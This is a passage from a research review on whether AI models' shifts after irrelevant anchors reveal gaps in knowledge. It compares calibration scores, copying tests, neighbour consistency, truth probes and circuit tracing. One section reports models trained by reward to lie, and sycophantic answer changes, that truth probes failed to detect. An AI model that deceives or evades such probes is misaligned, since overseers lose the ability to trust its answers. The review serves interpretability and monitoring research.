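A model may be unaffected by a cue only because it always gives the same default answer. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* tested five models on a pricing task with different anchors. GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 13 per cent and GPT-4.5 had one of 6 per cent. The other three models' answers had a standard deviation of 0 and did not change with the anchor. A fixed price can come from a default as easily as from knowledge of the market. Repeated sampling would not distinguish the two, because the answers would be completely consistent either way.

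Refusals can hide or distort a shift. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) studied whether models favour the first result on a search page, so the cue was a position rather than a number. Several models declined to choose in most trials of one version of the task. For Anthropic's Fable, the missing answers left even the direction of the effect uncertain.

If a model refuses to estimate quantities it does not know, a score based on its remaining answers will mostly cover questions it can answer, and the model will look resistant to irrelevant cues. The score omits the refusals, which may have been the best sign of missing knowledge. Huang and colleagues avoided this by forbidding refusals in the prompt, but a model that has to guess may produce numbers it would never normally offer. Bose recorded refusals as a separate outcome. In a task about dividing points between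 groups, adding a one-sentence personality description to the prompt sharply reduced refusals, so whether a model answers depends on more than what it knows.

Training could also produce resistance to anchors. A developer could reward a model for giving the same answer whatever number comes first, which would teach it to ignore a number from a slot machine without teaching it anything about Gandhi. No published study appears to have trained a model this way and then checked what it knew. But ordinary post-training already strengthens the link between certainty and resistance, so training does affect how models respond to anchors.

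Some current models may already ignore random numbers even when they do not know the answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 knew 70 per cent of the answers in Jhang's pilot. Suppose it also knew 70 per cent of the answers to the main questions and ignored the anchors on those, and that its index on the other 30 per cent was at least 0.4, the lower end of the range that Huang and colleagues give for people. Its average would then have been at least 0.12. The observed average was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.10.

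This rough calculation from ten pilot questions suggests that the model mostly ignored the random numbers on questions it couldn't answer. Knowing the approximate range of the answer would not easily explain this, because both anchors were within a factor of 1.5 of the truth and so were usually plausible. For a model like this, a small shift after a random number would be almost no evidence of what it knows.

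However, *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) had already found no anchoring in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on a task chosen because the model would not know the answer. GPT-3 had to estimate the length of a sequence of 40 to 60 characters after a small anchor between 10 and 29 or a large one between 71 and 90. The test used four versions of the task and 840 queries. In two versions, the average estimates were similar after small and large anchors. In the other two, they were higher after small anchors.

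The prompt contained the sequence, so GPT-3 lacked the skill to count its characters rather than a fact it could have learned. The task is therefore an imperfect test of missing knowledge. Even so, a detector that treated small or reversed shifts as a sign of knowledge would have wrongly classified GPT-3 as able to count the characters.

### Controls for a sound test

Better experimental design can address many of these problems, and several studies already do some of what is needed. The control prompt should replace only the number, as Owusu and colleagues did with a string of X's. Kapetanovic and colleagues included a prompt that described the text as a revision but gave no score. However, their prompt with a score also stated which attempt the text was, so comparing the two prompts does not isolate the effect of the score.

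Each question needs both a high and a low anchor. All the previous scores in the grading experiment were below 4, the threshold for accepting a text, so the experiment cannot show whether a high score would have raised the grades. It might not have. A closer look at GPT-4.1's probabilities showed a large change when the prompt included a previous score, but comparatively little further change when the score took a different value below the threshold. An invented example shows why this matters:

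| Prompt | Typical estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Bare question | 70 |
| Sentence with filler | 66 |
| Sentence with low anchor | 66 |
| Sentence with high anchor | 66 |

Comparing the low anchor with the bare question gives a shift of 4 towards the anchor. The other rows show that the whole shift came from the sentence rather than the number.

A test should also use several anchors at different distances, because a model may reject an implausible number but follow a plausible one. Jhang set the anchors from the true value, but a detector that works without an answer key must set them from the model's own control answers. Jacowitz and Kahneman's method, which takes the anchors from percentiles of the control answers, fails when a model always gives the same answer, because the two anchors are then equal and the index divides by zero. Setting the anchors by multiplying and dividing the model's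 typical answer by a fixed factor avoids this.

A test needs several wordings of each prompt. Bose describes a study by Pagliaro of eleven biases in eight models. For most of the biases in that study, the wording of the prompt contributed more uncertainty than chance variation in the answers did. Many effects that looked real across individual trials failed a stricter test across wordings. A test also needs many samples for each wording, or direct access to the model's probabilities, so that an uncertain model's ordinary variation is not mistaken for a shift.

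If the model chooses from a list, the order of the options has to change between trials, because models often favour a particular letter or position. If the anchor's value always came first, a preference for the first option would look like anchoring. Owusu and colleagues therefore tested each question with several orderings. In the version of the search experiment where models often declined to choose, position detectably affected nine models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points.

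Finally, the test needs questions that the model can certainly answer and questions that it cannot. Researchers have to check which are which for each model, since the share of answers known in Jhang's pilot ranged from 15 to 85 per cent. The unanswerable questions should include obscure real quantities as well as invented ones, because following the anchor is arguably rational when the quantity is invented. If the model shifts no further on the unanswerable questions than on the answerable ones, its shifts on other questions are not evidence of what it knows.

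## Comparison with confidence and calibration

An anchor test is worth running only if it provides something that a simpler confidence score does not. Researchers usually obtain a confidence score from the probability of the answer, the model's stated confidence, or the agreement among repeated answers, measured by wording or by meaning.

### Ways to measure confidence

The most direct score is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. If the answer has several fragments, the score is the product of their probabilities, so fragments with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. This takes one call to the model, but the researcher needs access to the probabilities. The score also treats different wordings as different answers, so a model that is equally likely to write "78" and "seventy-eight" looks less sure of Gandhi's age than it is.

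Another option is to ask the model. It can write a percentage, or it can say whether a proposed answer is correct, in which case the researcher compares the probabilities of the two replies:

stated confidence = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)]

A model's ratings of answers don't always match the answers it gives. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write matched its highest-rated answer on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions.

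A researcher can measure agreement across samples without using probabilities, by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model gives its most common answer. Suppose ten answers to the Gandhi question are "78" four times, "seventy-eight" twice, "He was 78" once, "72" twice and "64" once. Agreement is 0.4 if only identically worded answers count as the same, and 0.7 if all answers with the same meaning do.

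Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect confabulations, also groups answers by meaning but accounts for how the remaining answers are spread. In this example, the entropy is 1.47 nats over the five wordings but 0.80 nats over the three meanings, which have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The difference comes entirely from phrasing, which is irrelevant to Gandhi's age.

### Checking calibration

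To check calibration, researchers usually group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The Brier score, which doesn't require grouping, is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower values are better on both measures.

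In the earlier example of 100 answers, the model got 54 of 60 right when it was certain and 16 of 40 right when it was unsure. The table shows three ways it might report its confidence.

| Reporting style | Confidence when certain | Confidence when unsure | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibrated | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.79 |
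| Always the average | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The overconfident style has a calibration error of 0.19 because its confidence is 0.05 too high on 60 per cent of the answers and 0.40 too high on the rest. It still ranks the answers in the same order as the calibrated style, so it is equally good at finding errors. Always reporting 0.70 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find errors. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *ProbabilityBench* about a forecaster who always reports an event's base rate.

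Even the calibrated style reports 0.90 on the 6 confident errors, so good calibration does not expose them.

We can't directly check the calibration of the shift after an anchor, because the shift isn't a probability of being right. A shift of 0.24 suggests that an answer is more suspect than one with a shift of 0.03, but we can't infer from these numbers how likely either answer is to be wrong. To convert shifts into probabilities, a researcher would need questions with known answers, and the test's main advantage was that it didn't require them.

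### How well models are calibrated

Models' stated confidence is generally too high, though this depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. The models averaged 88 per cent confidence and 79 per cent accuracy. They were overconfident on logic problems but underconfident on easier science questions.

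In one of these tests, the models were given a person's sex and current age and had to estimate the person's age at death, a quantity much like Gandhi's age. They also had to give the chance that their estimate was within a certain number of years of the true age. For a margin of one year, their answers averaged 34.2 per cent, but the real chance, based on life tables, was 9.6 per cent. Over the whole test, the expected calibration error averaged 0.037 for the models trained to reason and 0.150 for the others.

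Some newer models do well on tests of stated confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25 per cent would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of the newest.

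A quarter of the questions were about things the models could not have known, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Models tended to report 25 per cent confidence on these, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. So when a model clearly lacks a fact, asking for its confidence can reveal this without an anchor. Bose's invented quantities were a similarly easy case.

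Obscure but real quantities are a harder case. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and Andreas asked models for probability distributions over 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with a certain combination of medical conditions. The models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates based on five random observations from the data, and their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. If susceptibility to anchors mostly follows confidence, it should be a poor guide to accuracy on such questions too.

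The score also matters. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared several on the same questions, with these expected calibration errors:

| Score | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer | 0.263 | 0.098 | 0.149 |
| Stated confidence, from "Yes" and "No" | 0.547 | 0.409 | 0.240 |
| Agreement across 10 samples | 0.220 | 0.170 | 0.236 |
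| Stated confidence corrected for rival answers, averaged with agreement | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.097 |

The paper's own method, in the last row, had by far the lowest calibration error for GPT-4.1, but the probability of the answer was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Reasoning before answering can change which confidence score is best calibrated. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared three scores on models that handle both images and text. The probability of the answer was best calibrated in 13 of 16 comparisons when the models answered without reasoning, but agreement across samples was best in 13 of 16 when they reasoned first. This may be because a model that has written out an argument for an answer then gives that answer a high probability, even if another attempt would have produced a different one.

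A model's stated confidence can depend on who gave the answer, which is an irrelevant cue. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models reported up to 26 per cent more confidence in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the model's overconfidence.

Training can also make a model's errors less confident. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalised it for confident errors, after which most of its remaining errors came with low confidence. Anchors fail to expose confident errors, so making them rarer may be more useful than looking for a cue that detects them.

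### The reason for the uncertainty

A confidence score shows how uncertain a model is but not why. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" A model that knew the winner of every championship might still give a different answer each time, because the question could refer to any of them. Its agreement score would then be as low as that of a model that didn't know any of the winners.

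Distinguishing ambiguity from missing knowledge matters in practice because a model should ask what an ambiguous question means but look up an answer it doesn't know. Adding information about a question's ambiguity can also improve error prediction, as *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports for every model and uncertainty score it tested.

One way to separate ambiguity in a question from gaps in the model's knowledge is to clarify the question in different ways. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) does this and measures how much the model's answers differ between clarifications. If they differ a lot, the original question was probably ambiguous. *From Answers to Interpretations* objects that gaps in the model's knowledge still affect its answers, and so affect the measure of ambiguity.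 It estimates ambiguity from the possible interpretations instead, without asking the model to answer each of them.

### The In-Context Learning Test

A cue might also separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a model will copy an answer from its prompt if it lacks the relevant knowledge, but not if many answers are acceptable. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many.

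Their In-Context Learning Test has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt and record the fragments it considers most likely to come next.
2. For each of these candidates, build a new prompt that contains the original text with the candidate attached, then a marker that starts a new document, then the original text again.
3. Run the model on each new prompt and calculate the entropy of its prediction for the next fragment.
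4. Take the lowest of these entropies. A low value means that the model has settled on one continuation, usually by copying the candidate, and the test interprets this as missing knowledge.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 to the numbers 64, 72 and 78, both when asked for Gandhi's age at death and when asked to pick one of the three at random. Its confidence is the same in both cases. If an earlier document gives Gandhi's age at death as 64, the probabilities might become 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and the entropy would fall from 1.09 to about 0.4 nats. If an earlier document shows someone picking 64 at random, the probabilities should stay the same, because the picks are independent.

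Ahdritz and colleagues first tested the idea on a small model that they trained on artificial questions. Each question and its answer formed a string of bits. The first bit showed whether the answer was fixed or random, the next bits identified the question, and the last bit was the answer. Fixed answers were chosen once, so the model could memorise them, while random answers were chosen again each time the question appeared.

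In the examples Ahdritz and colleagues show, the model initially gave the two possible answers to each question roughly equal probability. They then put a copy of the question, with an answer attached, before the original. For questions of the fixed kind, the model gave the attached answer more probability, whether or not it was right, but for questions of the random kind, the model's prediction did not change.

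A confidence score cannot reveal this result, because equally uncertain predictions responded differently to the same cue. But the setting made selective copying easy to learn. The first bit identified the kind of question, and some training prompts already contained the question with its answer, so the model could learn when copying would help. The experiment shows that a model can learn to copy selectively, but it does not show that training on ordinary text teaches a model to do so.

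### Results on real text

Ordinary text has no labels showing why a model is uncertain, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a substitute for the truth. They ran LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles written after its training. They selected places where its entropy fell within a narrow range, such as 2 to 3 bits, which is the uncertainty of choosing among four to eight equally likely fragments. If a larger LLaMA model was almost certain at the same place, they attributed the small model's uncertainty to missing knowledge. If the larger model was about as uncertain, they classified the small model's uncertainty as aleatoric.

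AUROC here is the chance that the test ranks a random case of missing knowledge above a random aleatoric one. It was between 0.68 and 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.61 for the 30-billion-parameter model. The model's own entropy had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.56. The cue therefore added a little information among predictions with similar confidence. These figures exclude the borderline cases.

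Some of the mistakes may come from the labels rather than the test. If neither model knows an obscure person's birthday, the larger model is uncertain too, so the method labels the uncertainty as aleatoric even though the birthday is a fact. A small model that copied the date from the cue would then count as a mistake by the test, although it had behaved as the theory predicts.

The test also depends on details unrelated to knowledge. In one set of comparisons, it scored 0.68 with a start-of-document marker and 0.56 with no marker. On Pythia models, it did no better than the models' own entropy, because they copied almost everything. If a model always responds to the cue the same way, a cue test cannot distinguish the reasons for its uncertainty.

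Ahdritz and colleagues also trained probes to predict from the small model's activations whether the larger model would be certain. A linear probe on LLaMA 7B had an AUROC of 0.94 on Wikipedia and 0.82 on code, which was not in the probe's training data. Including borderline cases reduced the Wikipedia score to about 0.8. A similar probe on a Pythia model scored 0.87, so that model's activations contained information about its uncertainty that the copying test did not detect.

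### Why an irrelevant number differs from a candidate answer

The In-Context Learning Test depends on the candidate being a claim about the answer, which may be true or false. A document that gives Gandhi's age is evidence if the question has a fixed answer, while a record of one random pick is no evidence about the next. A model that reasons well should therefore respond to the document and ignore the record. A slot machine's number is no evidence for either kind of question, so the same theory gives no reason to expect a larger shift when the model lacks knowledge. The shoplifter task also counts against using anchors to test knowledge, because the dice changed the sentences that the model Jev gave even though no single sentence was correct.

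Ahdritz and colleagues tested a variation closer to an irrelevant cue, using random fragments instead of the model's likely candidates. The AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.61 but remained above chance. However, the prompt still presented each random fragment as the continuation of the text, which made it more like an absurd claim than a number from a slot machine.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method is the closest successor, since it also relies on models accepting claims more readily when they know little about a topic. However, it uses this tendency to correct the model's stated confidence and does not try to separate missing knowledge from ambiguity.

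*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2026) has the same aim but studies prompts that teach a task through a few examples. Small changes to such prompts can have large and unpredictable effects, so the method changes the model's activations instead. It extracts the activations that matter most for the task, adds them back into the model, and treats the entropy that remains as aleatoric and the rest of the original entropy as epistemic.

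Chung and colleagues tested how well aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated, using synthetic tasks designed to raise one at a time. Giving some examples the wrong label should raise only aleatoric uncertainty, while asking about unfamiliar inputs should raise only epistemic uncertainty. Mostly the intended kind changed in larger models, but both changed in smaller ones. A method's failure to separate them in a small model may therefore be due to the model.

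### Answers that are consistent but easy to overturn

A cue test could also show how easily a model abandons an answer. The most striking example comes from *Illusions of Confidence?*, in an experiment where other AI agents agreed on a wrong answer. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 per cent on the 995 questions it had answered correctly in all 30 samples.

The researchers suggest that a model holds a fact more firmly when it also knows related facts. For each of 2,000 questions, they wrote an average of about eight neighbour questions about the correct answer. If the answer is a song, for instance, a neighbour question might ask whether it appears on a particular album. Their neighbour-consistency score for a question with m neighbours is

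score = share correct on the question × (product of the shares correct on the neighbours)^(1/m)

The second factor is a geometric mean. If a model always answers the main question correctly and gets three neighbour questions right 100, 90 and 40 per cent of the time, the score is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. If it always gets even one neighbour question wrong, the score is 0.

The main experiment used four models and only questions that each had answered correctly with perfect agreement. It compared the 35 per cent of questions with the highest scores to the 35 per cent with the lowest. One set of cues came from other agents, and the other from sources such as friends, blogs and academic papers. The table shows the percentage of accuracy lost.

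| Model | Other agents, high scores | Other agents, low scores | Sources, high scores | Sources, low scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

Questions with low scores lost more accuracy in every comparison, a difference that agreement across samples could not have predicted. The losses were much smaller than in the first experiment, partly because the prompts contained only one piece of interfering text. But even when six agents unanimously gave a wrong answer, Qwen3-30B still answered 62 per cent of low-scoring questions and 81 per cent of high-scoring questions correctly. The fall to 33.8 per cent was therefore probably largely due to the particular prompt or questions.

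Many of the cues were false claims. In some prompts the agents gave a wrong answer, and in others a source attributed facts about the right answer to the wrong one. The rest of the cues were true but irrelevant statements about the wrong answer. None used an irrelevant number. The table gives one figure for each setting, so it doesn't show how much of the loss came from each type of cue.

### Shallow knowledge or deference

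*Illusions of Confidence?* interprets the losses as a sign of shallow knowledge, and some of its examples fit that interpretation. One model consistently named Queen Emma as a co-founder of a hospital in Hawaii, but denied that she was remembered as the founder of a hospital there. After another agent correctly stated that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, the model named Victoria as the co-founder instead. Nobody had claimed that Victoria founded the hospital, so the model was not deferring to anyone. The mention of Victoria resembles a slot machine stopping on 79, since in both cases the model sees a wrong answer that nobody has endorsed.

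Deference explains other results better. When the researchers asked the models to reconsider their answers, Qwen3-30B's loss on low-scoring questions fell from 28.8 to 16.0 per cent. If this request contained no new information, the model must still have had access to many of the answers it had abandoned. Accuracy also rose markedly when one of the six agents gave the right answer. This result is harder to interpret because that agent both broke the consensus and supplied the answer.

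The training experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence that a model's resistance to interference can change while its knowledge stays much the same. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that it had not known. After ordinary training on reworded questions, it answered 92.4 per cent correctly without interference, but only 30.9 per cent with it. They then trained it further to give the same answers when other text came first, and the scores rose to 93.0 and 60.6 per cent. However, some of the added text was about related facts and may have deepened the model's knowledge.

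The neighbour-consistency score is also a flawed measure of deep knowledge. Questions with high scores tended to be about more popular and less difficult subjects, so the model may simply have been more certain of their answers. Perfect agreement across 30 samples does not rule this out, because the model can be more certain of some answers than others even when agreement is 100 per cent for all of them.

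Perfect agreement across 30 answers can hide differences in the model's confidence. The researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers more frequent. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and the model's probability for the right one is 0.90 before the temperature adjustment. After it, the model gives the right answer about 96 per cent of the time and has a 28 per cent chance of giving it 30 times in a row. If the unadjusted probability is 0.99, the chance of 30 right answers in a row is 96 per cent. Questions of both kinds could easily be among the 995 with perfect agreement.

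If a cue then adds 4 to the logit of the wrong answer, the unadjusted probability of the right answer falls from 0.90 to 0.14 in the less certain model, but only from 0.99 to 0.64 in the more certain one. Some of the differences in resistance could therefore come from differences in confidence that 30 samples are too few to reveal. Comparing questions with the same probability, rather than the same agreement, would test this.

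Both interpretations are probably partly right. Even on the questions with the highest scores, accuracy fell by 11 to 19 per cent when the cue came from other agents, which is hard to explain by a lack of related knowledge alone. An irrelevant number, such as one from a slot machine, would make deference less likely because it isn't anyone's opinion about the answer. But it might also be too weak to change such consistent answers, as anchors usually were on Bose's general-knowledge questions.

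### Cost and access

The methods differ widely in how much computation they need and in their other requirements. The table assumes 30 samples for methods that must estimate probabilities from repeated answers.

| Method | Calls for one question | Access needed | Known answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the answer | 1 | Probabilities | No |
| Stated confidence | 1 or 2 | Text, or probabilities for the yes-or-no version | No |
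| Agreement or semantic entropy | 30 | Text, plus a way to compare meanings | No |
| Anchor test with probabilities | 3 for each wording | Probabilities | No |
| Anchor test with samples | 90 for each wording | Text | No |
| In-Context Learning Test | 1, plus 1 for each candidate | Probabilities | No |
| Neighbour consistency | About 108 | Text | Yes, for the question and its neighbours |
| Probe from Ahdritz and colleagues | 1 | Activations | No, but training needs a larger model |

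Neighbour consistency takes the most work and is the least suitable for checking a new answer. It requires 30 samples of the main question and 10 of each neighbour question, and someone has to know the right answer before writing the neighbour questions. It can show which known facts a model is likely to abandon, but not whether an unfamiliar answer is true.

Providers of commercial models often withhold probabilities, which can weaken methods that use them. On GPT-4.1, Wang and Stengel-Eskin's method had a calibration error of 0.089 with probabilities and 0.161 without them. Its AUROC fell from 0.786 to 0.605, well below the 0.750 that agreement across samples achieved using text alone.

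An anchor test has to run the control prompt, which already provides a confidence score. If the model's probabilities are available, the high and low anchors add two calls for each wording. Otherwise, the anchors add 60 samples to the 30 that the agreement score needs.

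## Comparison with probes of internal representations

An anchor test uses changes in a model's answers to infer what the model knows. A truth probe is meant to read this knowledge from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the probe really detects truth, it could show whether an anchor changes the information inside the model or only its answer.

### How a truth probe works

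For each fragment of text, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers that later layers build on. In Llama-3.3-70B each list has 8,192 numbers. Training a linear probe takes three steps:

1. Collect statements that are known to be true or false.
2. Run the model on each statement and record the activations at one layer, either at the last fragment or averaged over all of them.
3. Find a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones.

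In the usual version, logistic regression, the probe converts the weighted sum into a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Suppose each list had two numbers, the weights were 1.5 and −1, and b was −0.5. If "Gandhi died at 78" produced the activations 2 and 1, the sum would be 1.5 and the probability 0.82. If "Gandhi died at 64" produced 0.5 and 1.5, the sum would be −1.25 and the probability 0.22. A simpler kind of probe needs no fitting, because its weights are the average activations of the true statements minus the average activations of the false ones.

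Probes can be very accurate on statements like those in their training data. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear classifier separated true from false statements with over 95 per cent accuracy in the middle and last layers of Llama 3 8B. But unlike an anchor test, a probe needs labelled statements and access to activations, which companies rarely give for commercial models.

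### Properties that go with truth

A probe learns whatever separates true from false statements in its training data, which may be something that only correlates with truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes two examples from earlier work. Azaria and Mitchell found that their truth probes' readings also correlated with sentence length and word frequency. Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that a probe might detect how commonly people believe a statement.

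*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. The true bit and the answer the game prescribes always match with an ally and always differ with a rival, so a probe trained only on conversations with an ally could be detecting either one.

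Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B by reward until it lied to the rival every time. A probe trained on ally conversations then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, so it almost always scored cases with bit 0 above cases with bit 1. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the information despite the first probe's failure. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples. Because the bit appeared in the prompt, this probe may have read a retained copy of it rather than anything like a belief.

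Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) faced a similar ambiguity in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*. They told models to judge statements truthfully, neutrally or deceptively, and trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the "True" or "False" that it called for. The probes worked well in all three cases. But under the deceptive instruction, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the required answer also predicts the truth if its sign is reversed. Its success shows that the activations still distinguish true from false statements, but not whether the model represents the truth or the required answer.

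On easy questions without an anchor, the right answer is usually the one the model is about to give, so a probe trained on those questions might track the model's choice. Its reading would then shift when an anchor changed the model's answer, even if the model's stored knowledge stayed the same.

### How well probes generalise

By 2025 researchers disagreed about whether models have a general direction for truth, meaning one set of probe weights that works across subjects. Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. had found that the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, so a probe trained on one task worked poorly on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel et al. (2026) argue that models have both general and specialised directions, and that training a probe on a single subject often fails to find the general one.

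Probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B with any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. The same probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two kinds of lying. In one, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectations. In the other, the model abandoned its original answer to a science or mathematics question after a user who claimed expertise preferred a different one.

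A probe trained on all the data together did well on all of it, including both kinds of lying, so the earlier failures do not rule out a general direction. They do show that a probe that works on plain statements may fail on a prompt that contains a cue. The cue in this test is the user's opinion, which is a claim about the answer rather than an irrelevant number. But an anchor test needs a probe to handle the same situation, in which the model's answer has changed but its knowledge may not have.

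Post-training seems to make probes perform worse on answers changed to please a user. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but ethics) had an AUROC of 0.74 on these answers in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

Ying and colleagues predicted how well a probe would transfer to new data by comparing its weights with those of a probe trained on that data. Their predictions were almost perfect (R² of 0.98) when the comparison gave more importance to directions in which the activations varied a lot, while an ordinary comparison gave an R² of 0.56. This method is better for explaining failures than for preventing them, because using it for anchored prompts would first require training a second probe on them.

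Even a probe that detects truth accurately may rely on information that the model doesn't use. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along specialised truth directions, the model's preference for right answers over wrong ones rose slightly, by 0.05 on average on a logarithmic scale. Pushing along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. A steady reading from a general probe would therefore show that the information is still available, but not that it influences the answer.

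### The pathways that carry an anchor

Tracing an anchor's effect through the model gives a different kind of internal evidence. Owusu and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small part of the model that accounts for this effect. They measured the effect as the change in the logit difference between the correct option and the anchor's option on their 100 multiple-choice questions.

They treated the model as a network. Its nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Its edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. For every node and edge, they estimated how much the anchor changed the signal there and how strongly that signal affected the logit difference. They then ranked them by these estimates and tested the highest-ranked ones together.

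In the test, the model runs on the control prompt, but everything outside the circuit receives the activations from the anchored prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the anchor's effect that the circuit undoes:

faithfulness = (difference with circuit − difference with anchor) / (difference without anchor − difference with anchor)

If the logit difference is 3 on the control prompt, 1 on the anchored prompt and 2.8 in the mixed run, the faithfulness is 0.9.

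Averaged over circuits of all sizes, the best edge-level method scored between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with at most 0.71 for methods that select whole components. An anchor's effect thus seems to depend more on particular connections than on a few "biased" components. These averages somewhat overstate how well the circuits perform, because half of the scale covers circuits that keep more than half of all edges. With the sizes tested, a method whose circuits recovered nothing until they contained every edge would score 0.25, about what most random circuits scored.

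Faithfulness with only 5 per cent of the edges is more informative. The table compares each model's own circuit with the circuit for the opposite anchor and with the circuit from the model's other version (base or instruction-tuned). Values above 1 mean the circuit overshot.

| Model | Anchor | Own circuit | Opposite anchor's circuit | Other version's circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | Low | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
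| Qwen2.5-7B, base | High | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | Low | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | High | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | Low | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | High | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | Low | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | High | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

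Low and high anchors seem to act through largely the same pathways. When circuits were limited to 5 per cent of a model's edges, about two thirds of the edges in the low-anchor circuit were also in the high-anchor circuit, compared with about 5 per cent for two random selections. In the base models, each circuit worked almost equally well for both anchors. This was less true of the instruction-tuned Qwen model, where one circuit overshot the effect and the other recovered less than half of it.

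Circuits transferred less reliably between base and instruction-tuned versions, mainly for low anchors. The two versions still shared about 65 per cent of these edges, and the averages over all circuit sizes were at least 0.90. Instruction tuning appears to change which connections matter most without creating a separate pathway for the anchor.

A smaller logit difference does not show what happened to the model's stored knowledge. If the difference between the correct option and the anchored one falls from 3 to 1, the anchor may have raised the anchored option's logit by 2 or lowered the correct option's logit by 2. Even in the second case, the model may have retrieved the fact, since later computation could have suppressed it.

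The multiple-choice format also allows a shortcut, because the anchor's number appears both in the slot-machine sentence and in the list of options. Connections that match the two could favour that option without involving anything the model knows about the question. The circuits show which connections carry the effect but not what information they carry, and the analysis did not separate questions the models could answer from those they could not.

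Research on other cues suggests that much of the change happens after the model has retrieved the relevant information. In the experiment by Kukreja and colleagues, an irrelevant sentence lowered the logit of "Berlin" but barely changed the information attached to "Germany". *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) studied a stronger cue, a user's wrong opinion. The model's activations with and without the opinion hardly differed in the early and middle layers but diverged sharply in the final ones. Anchors may not follow this pattern in every model, since their pathways lay mostly in the first half of the network in the Llama models and in the middle and later layers in the Qwen models.

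### Unstable answers and stable probes

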